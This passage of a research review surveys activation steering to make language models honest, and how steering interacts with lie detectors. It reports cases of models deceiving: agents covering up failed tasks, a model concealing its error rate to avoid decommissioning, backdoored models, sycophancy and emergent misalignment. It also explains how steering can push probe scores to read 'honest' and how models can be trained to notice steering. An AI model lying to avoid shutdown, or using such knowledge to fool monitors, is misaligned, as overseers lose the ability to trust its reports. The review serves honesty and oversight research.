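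The steering that produced these gains also worsened the model's answers to ordinary requests. The researchers measured this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to the same request. A win rate of 50% for the steered model would mean that steering did no harm.

| Edit on Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | Crewmate wins | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
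| None | 53.6% | 49% | 50% (parity) |
| Fixed addition | 77.1% | not reported | about 9% |
| Target shift | 81.2% | 95% | about 9% |
| Reflection | 75.5% | 80% | about 42% |

The edit that produced the highest honesty scores also made the model's ordinary answers worse about nine times in ten. Reflection scored roughly six points lower on MASK but preserved most of the answers' quality.

This also complicates the Among Us result, because crewmates win more often when the impostors play badly as well as when they confess. The researchers left fixed addition out of the game for this reason. But the target shift did as badly as fixed addition on AlpacaEval, so part of its 95% win rate could come from poor play. The 80% under reflection is better evidence that honesty raised the win rate.

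### Why the threshold caught ordinary text

The target shift is supposed to leave honest tokens alone, but its win rate was low because it also edited tokens in ordinary replies. The logistic regression had learned to separate replies that admit a failure from replies that cover one up. An answer to a cooking question does neither, and the training examples don't determine which side of the boundary it falls on. In Llama, activations from ordinary requests fell near the boundary or below it. The target shift treated those below it as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target, which was a large, unnecessary edit. Reflection barely moved the tokens close to the boundary.

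A lie detector that misjudged the cooking answer would only raise a false alarm, whereas a steering method that misjudges it spoils the answer.

Whether steering harms capabilities depends on the model and the trait. The target shift preserved capabilities when the researchers steered Qwen for honesty and Llama for compassion. Moving the threshold could help with the difficult case, steering Llama for honesty, but lowering it to spare more ordinary tokens would also leave more dishonest ones uncorrected. Herbster and colleagues list the choice of threshold as an open problem and estimate a roughly 40% chance that their method can run permanently without recalibration.

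Their search for good settings did not reveal the damage. They had kept only settings whose coherence stayed within 90% of the honest baseline, but coherence meant fluency, structure and grammar. A steered model can write a fluent answer that is much less useful than its unsteered answer, so anyone who judges steering by whether the text still reads well could easily miss the loss.

Steering could also make the model repeat itself in longer conversations. In 20 conversations of five turns each, a simulated user asked about a different part of a concealed failure at every turn. All three edits kept the model honest throughout. Fixed addition caused the most repetition, both within a reply and from one turn to the next. With reflection, the model repeated itself about as much as an honest model without steering.

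### Spreading the edit across layers

Herbster and colleagues edited a single layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, published in December 2025, spread the edit over many. They calculated a separate direction for each layer and set its strength with a bell curve:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here ℓ is the layer, μ is the layer where steering is strongest, and σ sets how quickly the strength falls off on either side. The μ and σ in the token edits are different quantities. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61%, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

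Bell-curve steering beat both no steering and single-layer steering on MASK in six of the seven models tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. It raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Single-layer steering made two Qwen models less honest, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model from 27.0% to 24.4%, whereas bell-curve steering raised that model to 33.9%. The exception was a Mistral model, where bell-curve steering raised honesty from 18.9% to 32.9% but single-layer steering reached 40.7%.

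A bell curve edits more layers, so its better results could have come from a greater total steering strength. To check this, Góral and colleagues took two of the models and divided the same total strength in other ways: at random, equally among all layers, or equally within a band around the best single layer. The bell curve did best on both models, which suggests that how the strength is distributed also matters.

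Even after steering, most of these small models were honest in fewer than 40% of cases by this measure. The researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark, which may slightly inflate the scores for both kinds of steering. Because they tested mainly on MASK, it is unclear how much steering with the bell curve harms ordinary answers.

Pham and colleagues tried to improve the direction instead. The difference of means is zero when two classes have the same average, even if they are easy to tell apart. Suppose honest activations sit at −1 and 1 along some axis, and dishonest ones at −5 and 5. Both classes average zero, but the dishonest activations are farther from it. The method multiplies each activation by a large random matrix and applies a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently, which turns the difference in spread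 into a difference in averages. It then adds the steering vector in this larger space and converts the result back. The researchers report that this steers models toward truthfulness better than earlier methods. The procedure works for whatever property the examples define, and they also used it to make models comply with harmful requests, which it did more effectively than the method they compared it with.

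### Steering against fine-tuning

An earlier comparison was much less favourable to steering. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published work by Wang and colleagues on making dishonest models tell the truth. They used 32 model organisms with different forms of dishonesty, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Their best method was to fine-tune the models, on data unrelated to the test cases, to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. A summary from the training site DAIR.AI, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports an improvement from 27% to 65%.

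Steering elicited honesty only weakly in that study. Herbster and colleagues report that it reduced the dishonesty rate on MASK by about 15%. Their own target shift reduced the rate by about 60%, from 46.4% to 18.8%. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had also found that simple prompting did better than steering on *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that covers steering towards many kinds of concept.

Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the examples used to find the direction and the search for the best layer. Their results make this plausible. Honesty fell quickly away from layer 26, so a poor choice of layer could make a good direction look useless. Their examples came from the model's own replies, and each pair differed only in whether the model was to admit a specific failure. On one set of models with hidden behaviours, their direction also clearly outperformed an earlier honesty-steering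 tool. Their results show that steering can work much better than Wang and colleagues found, but not that it beats fine-tuning, because they mainly compared steering methods with one another.

Fine-tuning may have had an easier task than steering because the dishonesty was superficial. When Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether their own statements were true, the answers identified lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. In its summary, DAIR.AI interprets this as evidence that coherent, strategic deception does not arise easily. If a model can still recognise its own lies, fine-tuning only has to teach it to report what it already represents as true. Fine-tuning can adjust many weights to do this, while steering has to get the same result from a shift along one direction.

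Góral and colleagues found that their bell curve beat fine-tuning on both models where they compared the two. This is little evidence against the method that did best at Anthropic, because the two studies used different kinds of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained models on honest answers, while Góral and colleagues trained small add-on weights to reproduce the contrast between honest and dishonest activations from which they had built their steering vectors.

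In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret, and they warn that further fine-tuning may erase the deceptive behaviour instead of making the model honest about it. The model would then stop lying because it had nothing left to hide, and the test would record a success. This could explain some of the rise from 27% to 65% after fine-tuning, although they studied different models. Steering does not change the weights, so a researcher can switch it off and check that the model still lies without it.

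## Why a direction that detects falsehood often fails to correct it

Honesty steering can produce large gains, but several studies from 2026 describe directions that detect falsehoods well and do little when a developer steers along them. Both results can hold because a detector needs a quantity that differs between true and false outputs, while steering needs one that the later layers use to produce the output.

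### Prediction without control

Suppose a user asks for the capital of a country that does not exist, and the prompt affects two separate features inside the model, "unfamiliar name" and "choice of words". Only "choice of words" affects the answer. A probe on "unfamiliar name" can still predict very well when the model will invent a capital, because the same prompts affect both features. But if a developer edits "unfamiliar name", the probe's score changes and the answer stays the same.

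The same point in algebra: suppose the answer depends on how far the activation h lies along some direction u. Steering adds αv, so

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

If u and v both have length one, u·v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine is 0, moving the activation along v leaves the answer unchanged, even when the move is large. But v may still be an excellent detector, since detection depends only on whether v·h differs between true and false statements in the data. Real models are more complicated because later layers transform the edited activation non-linearly.

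Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a by-product of this kind in four model families. Ghosh asked the models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, they affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the truth probes' scores for those falsehoods moved towards "true". Removing the truth directions from the activations removed at most 13% of the role's effect on the answers, though it should have removed most of it if the answers depended on what the probes measure. Another probe, placed where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. The study tested only linear probes, so the role could still work through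 a more complicated representation of truth.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

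They then instructed the model to answer incorrectly and deleted groups of its features. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Deleting features from both lists then changed 12% of the answers, and deleting the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

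Even the effective deletions did not make the model more truthful. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not rise above 40%. Deleting the shared features seems to have made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not the statement was true.

### Invented countries and code fences

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues measured the angle between a direction that detects a problem and one that fixes it. They gave Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.0. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

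The model's output weights contain one vector for each token the model can write. An activation that lies further along a token's vector makes that token more likely. The refusal direction is the average of the vectors for words that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average for words that begin an ordinary answer. The detection direction is the average for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris".

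The cosine between the detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Pushing the activation 15 units along the detection direction therefore moves it only 1.8 units along the refusal direction. A second detection direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real things, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. It also separated invented things from real ones almost perfectly, but steering along it made the model invent more answers.

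By contrast, a direction that detected output format could also change it. When Gemma writes JSON, a common data format, it always wraps the text in a code fence, which is a line of three backticks above and below. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished fenced replies from unfenced ones. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every reply and left the answers correct, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

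*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a cosine near 1 for the format case, but this holds by construction because the same vector is used for both detection and steering. When the researchers instead built a format detector from activations, it was almost at right angles to the vector that steered successfully. The cosine therefore does not predict whether steering will succeed. Similarly, the cosine between detection and refusal was only 0.20 in Llama-3.2-1B, although the model declined every question about an invented thing without any steering. The researchers suggest that a more useful test is whether the direction that steers can also detect. The format direction could, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 on invented things.

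A single direction can also be used both to detect and to change the language a model writes in. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction found in the activations reliably changed the output language in several model families. The layers where this worked varied between models, and removing the direction did not erase the model's representation of the language.

Galeone and colleagues tried to fix the problem for invented things by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. This reduced the angle between them from 83 to 68 degrees, so a push of 15 units along the rotated direction moves the activation about 5.6 units along the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on less obvious ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" The model wrongly refused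 one of 55 questions about real things.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the rotation, because the researchers compared the rotated direction with no steering and did not report results for the unrotated one on the same questions. In an earlier trial on 20 easier questions, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. On a larger set, with 100 questions about invented things, the unrotated direction had already reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. "Failed control" is therefore too strong a description of the unrotated direction, although it fits the one the researchers built from average activations.

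### Two attempts that corrected nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a more complete failure. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions each. For each model, they found a direction separating the activations behind right and wrong answers, then added it to the activations at six strengths, three of them negative. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

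The test was narrow. The researchers edited one layer at a time, and only at the last position before the answer. Six of the seven models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The directions were also weak detectors, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen with a direction that detects well.

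An exact zero is also odd. Roy and colleagues got zero even when the models chose their words partly at random, when a second attempt at a trivia question should occasionally succeed by luck. Steering a model successfully with the same procedure would have shown that the edit and the scoring worked, but they report no such case.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B lie in a role-play about facts it could otherwise state correctly. Subtracting its activations on honest answers from those on lies gave a direction. Adding this direction to honest runs produced no convincing lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. The additions had at first appeared to work every time because Nyoma counted any answer without the correct word as a lie, but the outputs were incoherent, such as "Snowfall" for Everest.

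Nyoma concludes that deception is readable but not writable, and contrasts these steering failures with an AUROC of 0.93 for detection. That figure is an average over three model families and comes from a different probe, trained on one family and tested on another, so it doesn't measure how well the direction that failed to steer Qwen detects deception. In another experiment in *Rift*, steering did help a little. Nyoma trained GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, to give wrong answers whenever a trigger word appeared. With the trigger present, steering raised correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs.

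### A test in which steering worked

Luikham (2026) got much better results with Llama-3.1-70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each prompt stated a fact, and a user then asked about it. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive the user, while others only gave it an incentive to, so any lie was spontaneous. Luikham derived one direction from the instructed lies and another from the spontaneous ones, then subtracted each separately from the model's activations at every token in layers 19 to 32.

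Luikham applied both directions to cases in which the model had spontaneously made something up. The instructed direction stopped the fabrication in 28 of 29 cases (96.55%) and the spontaneous direction in 25 (86.2%), a difference of only three cases. Random directions of the same strength, used as a control, stopped 35% of the fabrications. The judge model scored fabrication separately from omission, so a reply that merely withheld the fact could count as a success.

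The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, where these lies were hard to detect. Luikham's probes detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.604 at that token, compared with 0.981 on the tokens of the reply. This is the reverse of the by-product problem, because directions from that token controlled the output even though probes there could barely predict it.

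The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Did the model have the answer? | Where the edit applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Often not | One layer, one token | No wrong answers corrected |
| Nyoma, on Qwen | Yes | Several layers tried, during the reply | 0 of 8 truths restored |
| Galeone and colleagues, rotated direction | No, but it could decline | Late layers, during the reply | Refusals up from 13% to 60% on subtle inventions |
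| Luikham | Yes, in the prompt | 14 layers, every token | 86% to 97% of fabrications stopped |
| Herbster and colleagues, target shift | It had a belief to report | One layer, tokens on the dishonest side | MASK honesty up from 53.6% to 81.2% |

### Missing and suppressed knowledge

The successes in the table come from models that could already produce a true answer. Steering uses the same vector for every question, so it cannot supply a missing answer, such as "Canberra" for one question and "Ottawa" for another.

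Missing knowledge could explain much of the failure in the trivia test. The smaller models answered only about 10% to 30% of the questions correctly, and they probably had no correct answer stored for many of the rest. Their mistakes were hallucinations, but most were not lies. Only exact answers counted as successes, so a model that steering had made more cautious would still have scored zero. Galeone and colleagues counted refusals as successes, and by that standard steering helped.

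Missing knowledge does not explain the other failures. Nyoma used only facts that Qwen answered correctly when asked plainly, and Ghosh's models rarely affirmed the old falsehoods outside the role. In the game with a secret bit, the prompt contained the bit. Jayabahu steered the model along the direction that had recovered this bit perfectly, but small pushes had no consistent effect on the model's lies to rivals. The largest push was less than a tenth of the activation's typical length, so this is weak evidence about stronger steering. Together, these results suggest that a model must have the correct information for steering to correct its falsehoods, but that having it is not enough.

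### The examples used to find the direction

A detector can work well even if the honest and dishonest examples it was trained on also differ in other ways. If every lie in the data comes from a role-play, a direction that represents "this is fiction" will detect the lies. But steering the model away from fiction won't necessarily make it tell the truth.

Something like this probably happened in Nyoma's experiment. The lies came from long prompts that set up a fictional game, and the honest answers came from short, direct questions. When Nyoma added the resulting direction, the model produced what Nyoma calls "fiction-mode" text. In the GPT-2 experiment, the two prompts differed only by a trigger word, and steering recovered some correct answers. Herbster and colleagues also used closely matched pairs. However, a second direction that Nyoma built for Qwen from lies in a bluffing game worked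 no better than the first.

*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), compared good and poor examples more directly. The researchers tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect such models, steered no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The examples that make steering work may therefore require knowledge that an overseer doesn't have.

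The way a developer calculates the direction also matters, but no rule for choosing a method works for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio compared two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, logistic regression produced the better direction for detection, and the difference of means produced the better one for steering. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, the results were reversed, which they attribute partly to the data.

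### How much of the computation the edit reaches

A change at a single token may also be too small to last, because the model computes new activations for every later token, and these draw on the whole prompt as well as the edited token. Roy and colleagues edited one token, and they acknowledge that a broader edit might have succeeded where theirs failed. Luikham edited every token across 14 layers.

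Editing many tokens seems to matter more than editing many layers. Herbster and colleagues got large gains by changing only one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, but they could edit any token in the reply. Góral and colleagues did find that spreading the edit over more layers improved honesty in most of the smaller models they tested. Even a broad edit may not help if the direction is poor. Nyoma steered throughout the reply, at several layers and strengths, and restored no truths.

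No study here varied knowledge, examples and breadth of the edit separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Missing knowledge and the single-token edit could each explain most of the trivia result. Poorly matched examples are the most likely reason for Nyoma's failure, though the model was small and eight facts are very few. None of the three factors explains Ghosh's result well, because the models knew the facts, and the truth directions closely tracked their answers. The simplest explanation for that result is that the probes detected a by-product of the models' computation.

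### Separate directions for reading and steering

Often there is no single truth direction that a developer could use either to detect falsehoods or to steer the model, because very different directions can do the same job. Galeone and colleagues found two detection directions that both separated real from invented things almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. Luikham's two steering directions both suppressed fabrication, although their cosine was only 0.05 at the layer where Luikham compared them.

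A developer can look for a detector and a steering direction separately, using different examples, tokens and layers. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), the directions that best detected an agent's lies did not reduce them, while a separate honesty direction did. Each direction also needs its own test, because success at one task, such as a high AUROC in detection, does not show that the same direction will work for the other. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends testing both reading and steering before concluding that a representation affects behaviour.

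Two directions used for different purposes can still overlap. The directions that Luikham derived from the replies for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine of 0.52. If a developer steered along one and used the other as a detector at the same layer, the detector's score would shift by about half the length of the steering vector. With the cosine of 0.12 that Galeone and colleagues measured, it would shift by about an eighth.

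## What a monitor can still see once a model is steered

In *Caught and Corrected*, a post on a company founder's blog, Glover had a small Gemma model play an agent with a measured error rate of 12%, which would be decommissioned if its rate was above 5%. The prompt also ordered it to hide the problem. Without steering, the model described a slight uptick and an expected return to its standard 3.2%. When Glover added an honesty direction to its activations, it reported the 12%. As in the gradebook case, the corrected reply gives no sign that the model would have lied without steering.

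Steering can change a model's output, the reading a probe takes from its activations, and the record of how often it would have lied without steering. These don't necessarily change together. For example, steering could push the probe's reading to "honest" while the reply remains false. If steering does correct the reply, a full record of how often the model would have lied could still exist, provided the developer saved the necessary measurements.

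### How each edit changes a probe's score

The effect on a probe that reads the edited layer follows from algebra. Let the score be s = w·h + b, where a higher score means more honest and the detector flags anything below 0. If steering adds αv to the activation, the new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, give this formula for the case in which the probe and the steering use the same direction.

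The extra term, α(w·v), doesn't depend on h, so fixed addition moves every score by the same amount. If the term is 5, an honest reply at +2 moves to +7 and a lie at −2 moves to +3. The lie still scores lower, so AUROC, which measures only the order of the scores, stays the same, as Bajwa and Poesio point out. But the lie is now above the threshold of 0, so the detector no longer flags it. An overseer who knows about the edit can fix this by raising the threshold to 5.

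The target shift and reflection change only scores below the threshold, and they damage the reading more. The table shows how each edit changes the scores of two honest replies and two lies. It treats each reply as a single activation and assumes that the probe reads along the steering direction.

| | Before | Fixed addition of 5 | Target shift to +3 | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | +4 | +9 | +4 | +4 |
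| Honest reply | +2 | +7 | +2 | +2 |
| Lie | −2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Lie | −4 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Lies below 0 | 2 of 2 | None | None | None |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target shift gives both lies the same score, so the score no longer distinguishes a clear lie from a borderline one. Reflection gives each lie the same score as an honest reply, and the clearest lie gets the highest score. In this example, no new threshold can separate the lies from the honest replies after either edit.

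Stronger edits would make the lies easier to find again. Herbster and colleagues set their target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. A token moved there would score so far above ordinary honest text that the score would reveal the edit.

Steering may have much less effect on a detector that reads along a different direction. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.12, as in the test on invented countries, a push of 5 would raise a lie's score only from −2 to −1.4, and the detector would still flag it.

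That protection applies at the edited layer, and later layers can undo it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) followed edits through a Gemma model they trained to report them. They added vectors for 18 concepts at layer 28, and the edits' cosine with one shared direction rose from about 0.2 there to about 0.75 by layer 41. A developer who wants an independent detector should therefore measure how much steering changes the detector's score at the layer it reads.

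A probe's score can also turn honest when the correction fails. Gao and colleagues calculate how strong the edit must be to bring the probe to a chosen score. Suppose a lie scores −2 and the developer wants the probe to give a 95% probability of honesty, which is a score of about 2.94. If w has length one, an edit of strength α = 4.94 produces that score whatever the model goes on to write. Several directions in the previous section detected falsehoods without controlling them. If a developer steered along such a direction and then used it as the detector, the reply would stay false but the probe would score it as honest.

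### Measurements on steered models

The points above are derived rather than measured, and they assume the text stays fixed while the activations change. The closest direct measurement comes from *SteeringFrames* (2026), which steers a multimodal model through its input instead of editing its activations. It trains "frames", innocuous-looking changes to the input, to push the activations along a chosen direction. Without a frame, the model's refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.99. With a frame that made the model more compliant, the AUROC fell to 0.55.

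If this frame had shifted every request equally, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99, so the frame must have moved harmful requests further than harmless ones. Real steering can therefore damage a detector more than the formula for fixed addition predicts.

The frames were easy to detect when their directions were known. A probe on a frame's own direction fired on 91% to 100% of prompts, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Random noise of the same size triggered it on at most 7%. Probes on related directions often fired too, even though the cosines between those directions were only 0.12 to 0.48. When steering is strong, a small cosine between two directions therefore gives limited protection against a probe on one firing in response to the other.

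Direct edits leave traces as well. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B in random directions while keeping the length of the edited vectors constant. Linear probes could still distinguish edited from unedited activations very well, except near the last few layers. In a second test, which steered towards harmfulness, the probes became steadily more accurate as the edit got stronger. Herbster and colleagues measured how far steered replies lay along the honesty direction in Qwen3.6-27B. The average reading was up to about 50 standard deviations beyond the honest average under fixed addition, and up to about 15 under the other two edits.

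These extreme readings suggest that a steered model is in a different state from when it tells the truth unprompted. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested that idea on two simpler tasks, translating words into Spanish and putting verbs into the past tense. They took the activation from a run in which the model was doing the task correctly and copied it into a run with scrambled examples. Copying it at one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from copying at that layer and all later ones. Steering vectors at the same layer produced 54% and 82% of that gain on the two tasks, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the runs, and at natural size they did almost nothing.

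A probe trained on ordinary activations may therefore be operating far outside its tested range when applied to a steered model. Shih and colleagues also found that subtracting the steering vector a few layers later removed its effect on the task. A monitor might therefore be able to subtract a known edit before taking its reading, although they didn't test this with a detector.

The evidence on deception is partial and comes from one study, *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which steered agents that were about to cover up a failed task. In a plot of the activations, the steered ones had moved away from the deceptive examples and towards the honest ones. None of these studies compares a lie detector's AUROC on the same model before and after honesty steering, so the derivation remains a prediction for deception.

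### Saving the score before the edit

A developer can avoid much of the problem by taking the reading before steering the model. The steering code already has the unedited activation, and the target shift and reflection calculate its position along v to determine whether to change it. Herbster and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from doing this at every token of Llama-3.3-70B's replies, so saving the number would take very little extra computation.

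A useful log entry would contain the prompt, the score before the edit, the size of the edit and the final reply. With the target shift, the size of the edit is enough to recover the original score. If the target is +3 and the edit added 5, the token started at −2. With fixed addition, every edit is the same size, so a reader can't tell which replies needed correcting unless the log also includes the original scores.

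The score saved before the edit can still differ from the one an unsteered model would have produced. If the developer edits only layer 26, the activations that reach that layer come from unedited lower layers, both for the current token and for all the tokens before it. An edit to one token can therefore affect the next token's saved score only through the words the steered model has written.

That influence may be large. Once the Gemma agent has written that its error rate is 12%, the rest of the reply continues an honest answer, and even the unedited activations may score as honest. A log that averaged these scores over the whole reply could understate the model's tendency to lie. If the developer also edits lower layers, as in methods that spread steering over many layers, those edits change the saved scores directly.

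A monitor gets its cleanest reading at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steered text, but lies are hard to detect there. Glover's probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on the replies of four models, but only 0.45 to 0.59 on the last token of the prompt. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception showed a similar gap.

Agents that take many steps may give earlier warning. The agents in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* met obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file, then either reported the failure or covered it up. A detector could predict which they would do with an AUROC of 0.904, even without the last seven steps before the agent committed itself. The average AUROC across detectors was close to chance at the very start, at 0.512, but rose to 0.80 after ten steps. A developer could log these readings before starting to steer.

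A monitor will often also have a good layer to read below the one the developer edits. Glover could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could correct it from only 3 to 9.

If a detector reads a later layer, the developer could leave the prompt unedited and steer only the reply, but this makes steering much weaker. In Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios, the target shift raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 77 when applied to every token, but only to 42 when applied to just the reply.

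### Running the model again without steering

The most direct way to find out whether a model would have lied is to run it again on the same prompt with steering off. The agent experiment shows what this adds. Li, Guo and colleagues had an unsteered result for each of their 500 test tasks, half of them honest and half deceptive. Their system steered the 264 runs in which the detector predicted deception. From their published counts we can work out what happened to every run:

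| Group | Result without steering | Honest at the end | Deceptive at the end | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 216 deceptive | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Steered | 48 honest | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Left alone | 34 deceptive | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Left alone | 202 honest | 202 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who read only the final outputs would count 135 deceptive runs, or 27%. Comparing them with the unsteered runs shows that 250 were deceptive without steering, and that steering made 13 honest runs deceptive, which the overall improvement conceals. *The Agent Knew* also reports changes in both directions, on a smaller scale. In one test, honesty steering removed 30 lies from agents' reports and introduced 9.

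The log of edits also shows which runs the system tried to correct, and a reviewer with limited time should start with those. Of the 264 steered runs, 101 (38%) still ended in deception, compared with 14% of the 236 runs that the system left alone.

Rerunning every answer roughly doubles the computing bill, so a developer would probably rerun a random sample. If the model would lie in 1% of answers, 1,000 reruns would contain about 10 lies, with a standard error of about 3. With 10,000 reruns, the estimated lie rate would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Someone would still have to judge which answers are lies.

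Agents are harder to rerun because a second run might send another email or delete a file, so it would need a sealed copy of the environment. When a model chooses its words partly at random, a single rerun gives only one more sample of what the model tends to do, so it can't establish what the model would have written the first time.

### How many flags are lies after steering

Steering also changes how useful a detector's flags are, because fewer lies remain. In the earlier example, a model gives 100,000 answers, 1% of them lies, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose steering removes 60% of the lies, roughly what the target shift achieved on MASK, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

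| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in the output | 1,000 | 400 |
| Lies flagged | 900 | 360 |
| Honest answers flagged | 990 | 996 |
| Precision | 48% | 27% |
| Lies missed | 100 | 40 |

A reviewer would now read almost four flagged answers for each lie caught, up from about two. Users are still better off, because only 40 lies get past both steering and detection instead of 100. To bring precision back to 48%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.4% without lowering recall.

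The assumed recall of 90% is probably too high. The lies that remain after steering may be those the honesty direction represents poorly, and a detector built from similar examples could miss them too. If recall fell to 50%, precision would drop to 17%.

The numbers are different for a detector that reads the scores before the edit. If its readings are as good as before, it still flags 1,890 answers, and the model would have lied in 900 of them without steering, so its precision at predicting those lies stays at 48%. But steering corrects 540 of the 900, so only 360 of the flagged answers, or 19%, contain a lie. The developer needs to decide whether a flag should mean that the user received a lie or that the model was going to tell one.

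Flags from before the edit can also give an estimate of how often the model would have lied. If q is the share of answers that the detector flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, then the share of would-be lies is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here q is 1.89%, so p = 0.89% / 89% = 1%, which is correct. The estimate is accurate only if r and f are. If the detector catches 45% of the model's real lies instead of the 90% measured in testing, the formula gives 0.5%. If honest answers in deployment trigger it 1.5% of the time, the formula gives 1.6%. Rerunning a sample without steering would reveal errors of this size.

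### A more honest model that is still misaligned

A monitor that recorded every lie would still miss other kinds of bad behaviour. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with the honesty direction from the original model.

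| Model | MASK honesty | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with target shift | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with reflection | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The steered model scores much better than the original on MASK, which measures honesty, but it still gives more than half as many misaligned responses as the original. An overseer who treated honesty as a stand-in for alignment would overestimate how much steering had improved the model's alignment.

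This is weaker evidence that steering hides problems than it may seem, because the remaining misaligned responses were visible in the output and honesty steering was not meant to remove them. A model with bad aims is arguably easier to oversee if it is honest about them. The result is more worrying for a developer who monitors the steered model only for lies.

The direction from the original model still worked after the fine-tuning, so a developer might be able to build a detector on a trusted version of a model and keep using it on later versions. However, the experiment tested only steering, and only after one fairly light round of fine-tuning.

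### Models that notice steering

Comparing steered and unsteered runs assumes that a model doesn't react to being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that developers can train models to notice steering. They fine-tuned seven models, and in some training examples they added a vector for a concept, such as "London", about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The models had to report whether a vector had been added and, if so, name the concept.

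Before this training, the models reported injections in 0% to 8% of cases. Afterwards, the models detected 43% to 95.5% of injections on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The best model also named the right concept 71% of the time. No model reported an injection in unedited runs.

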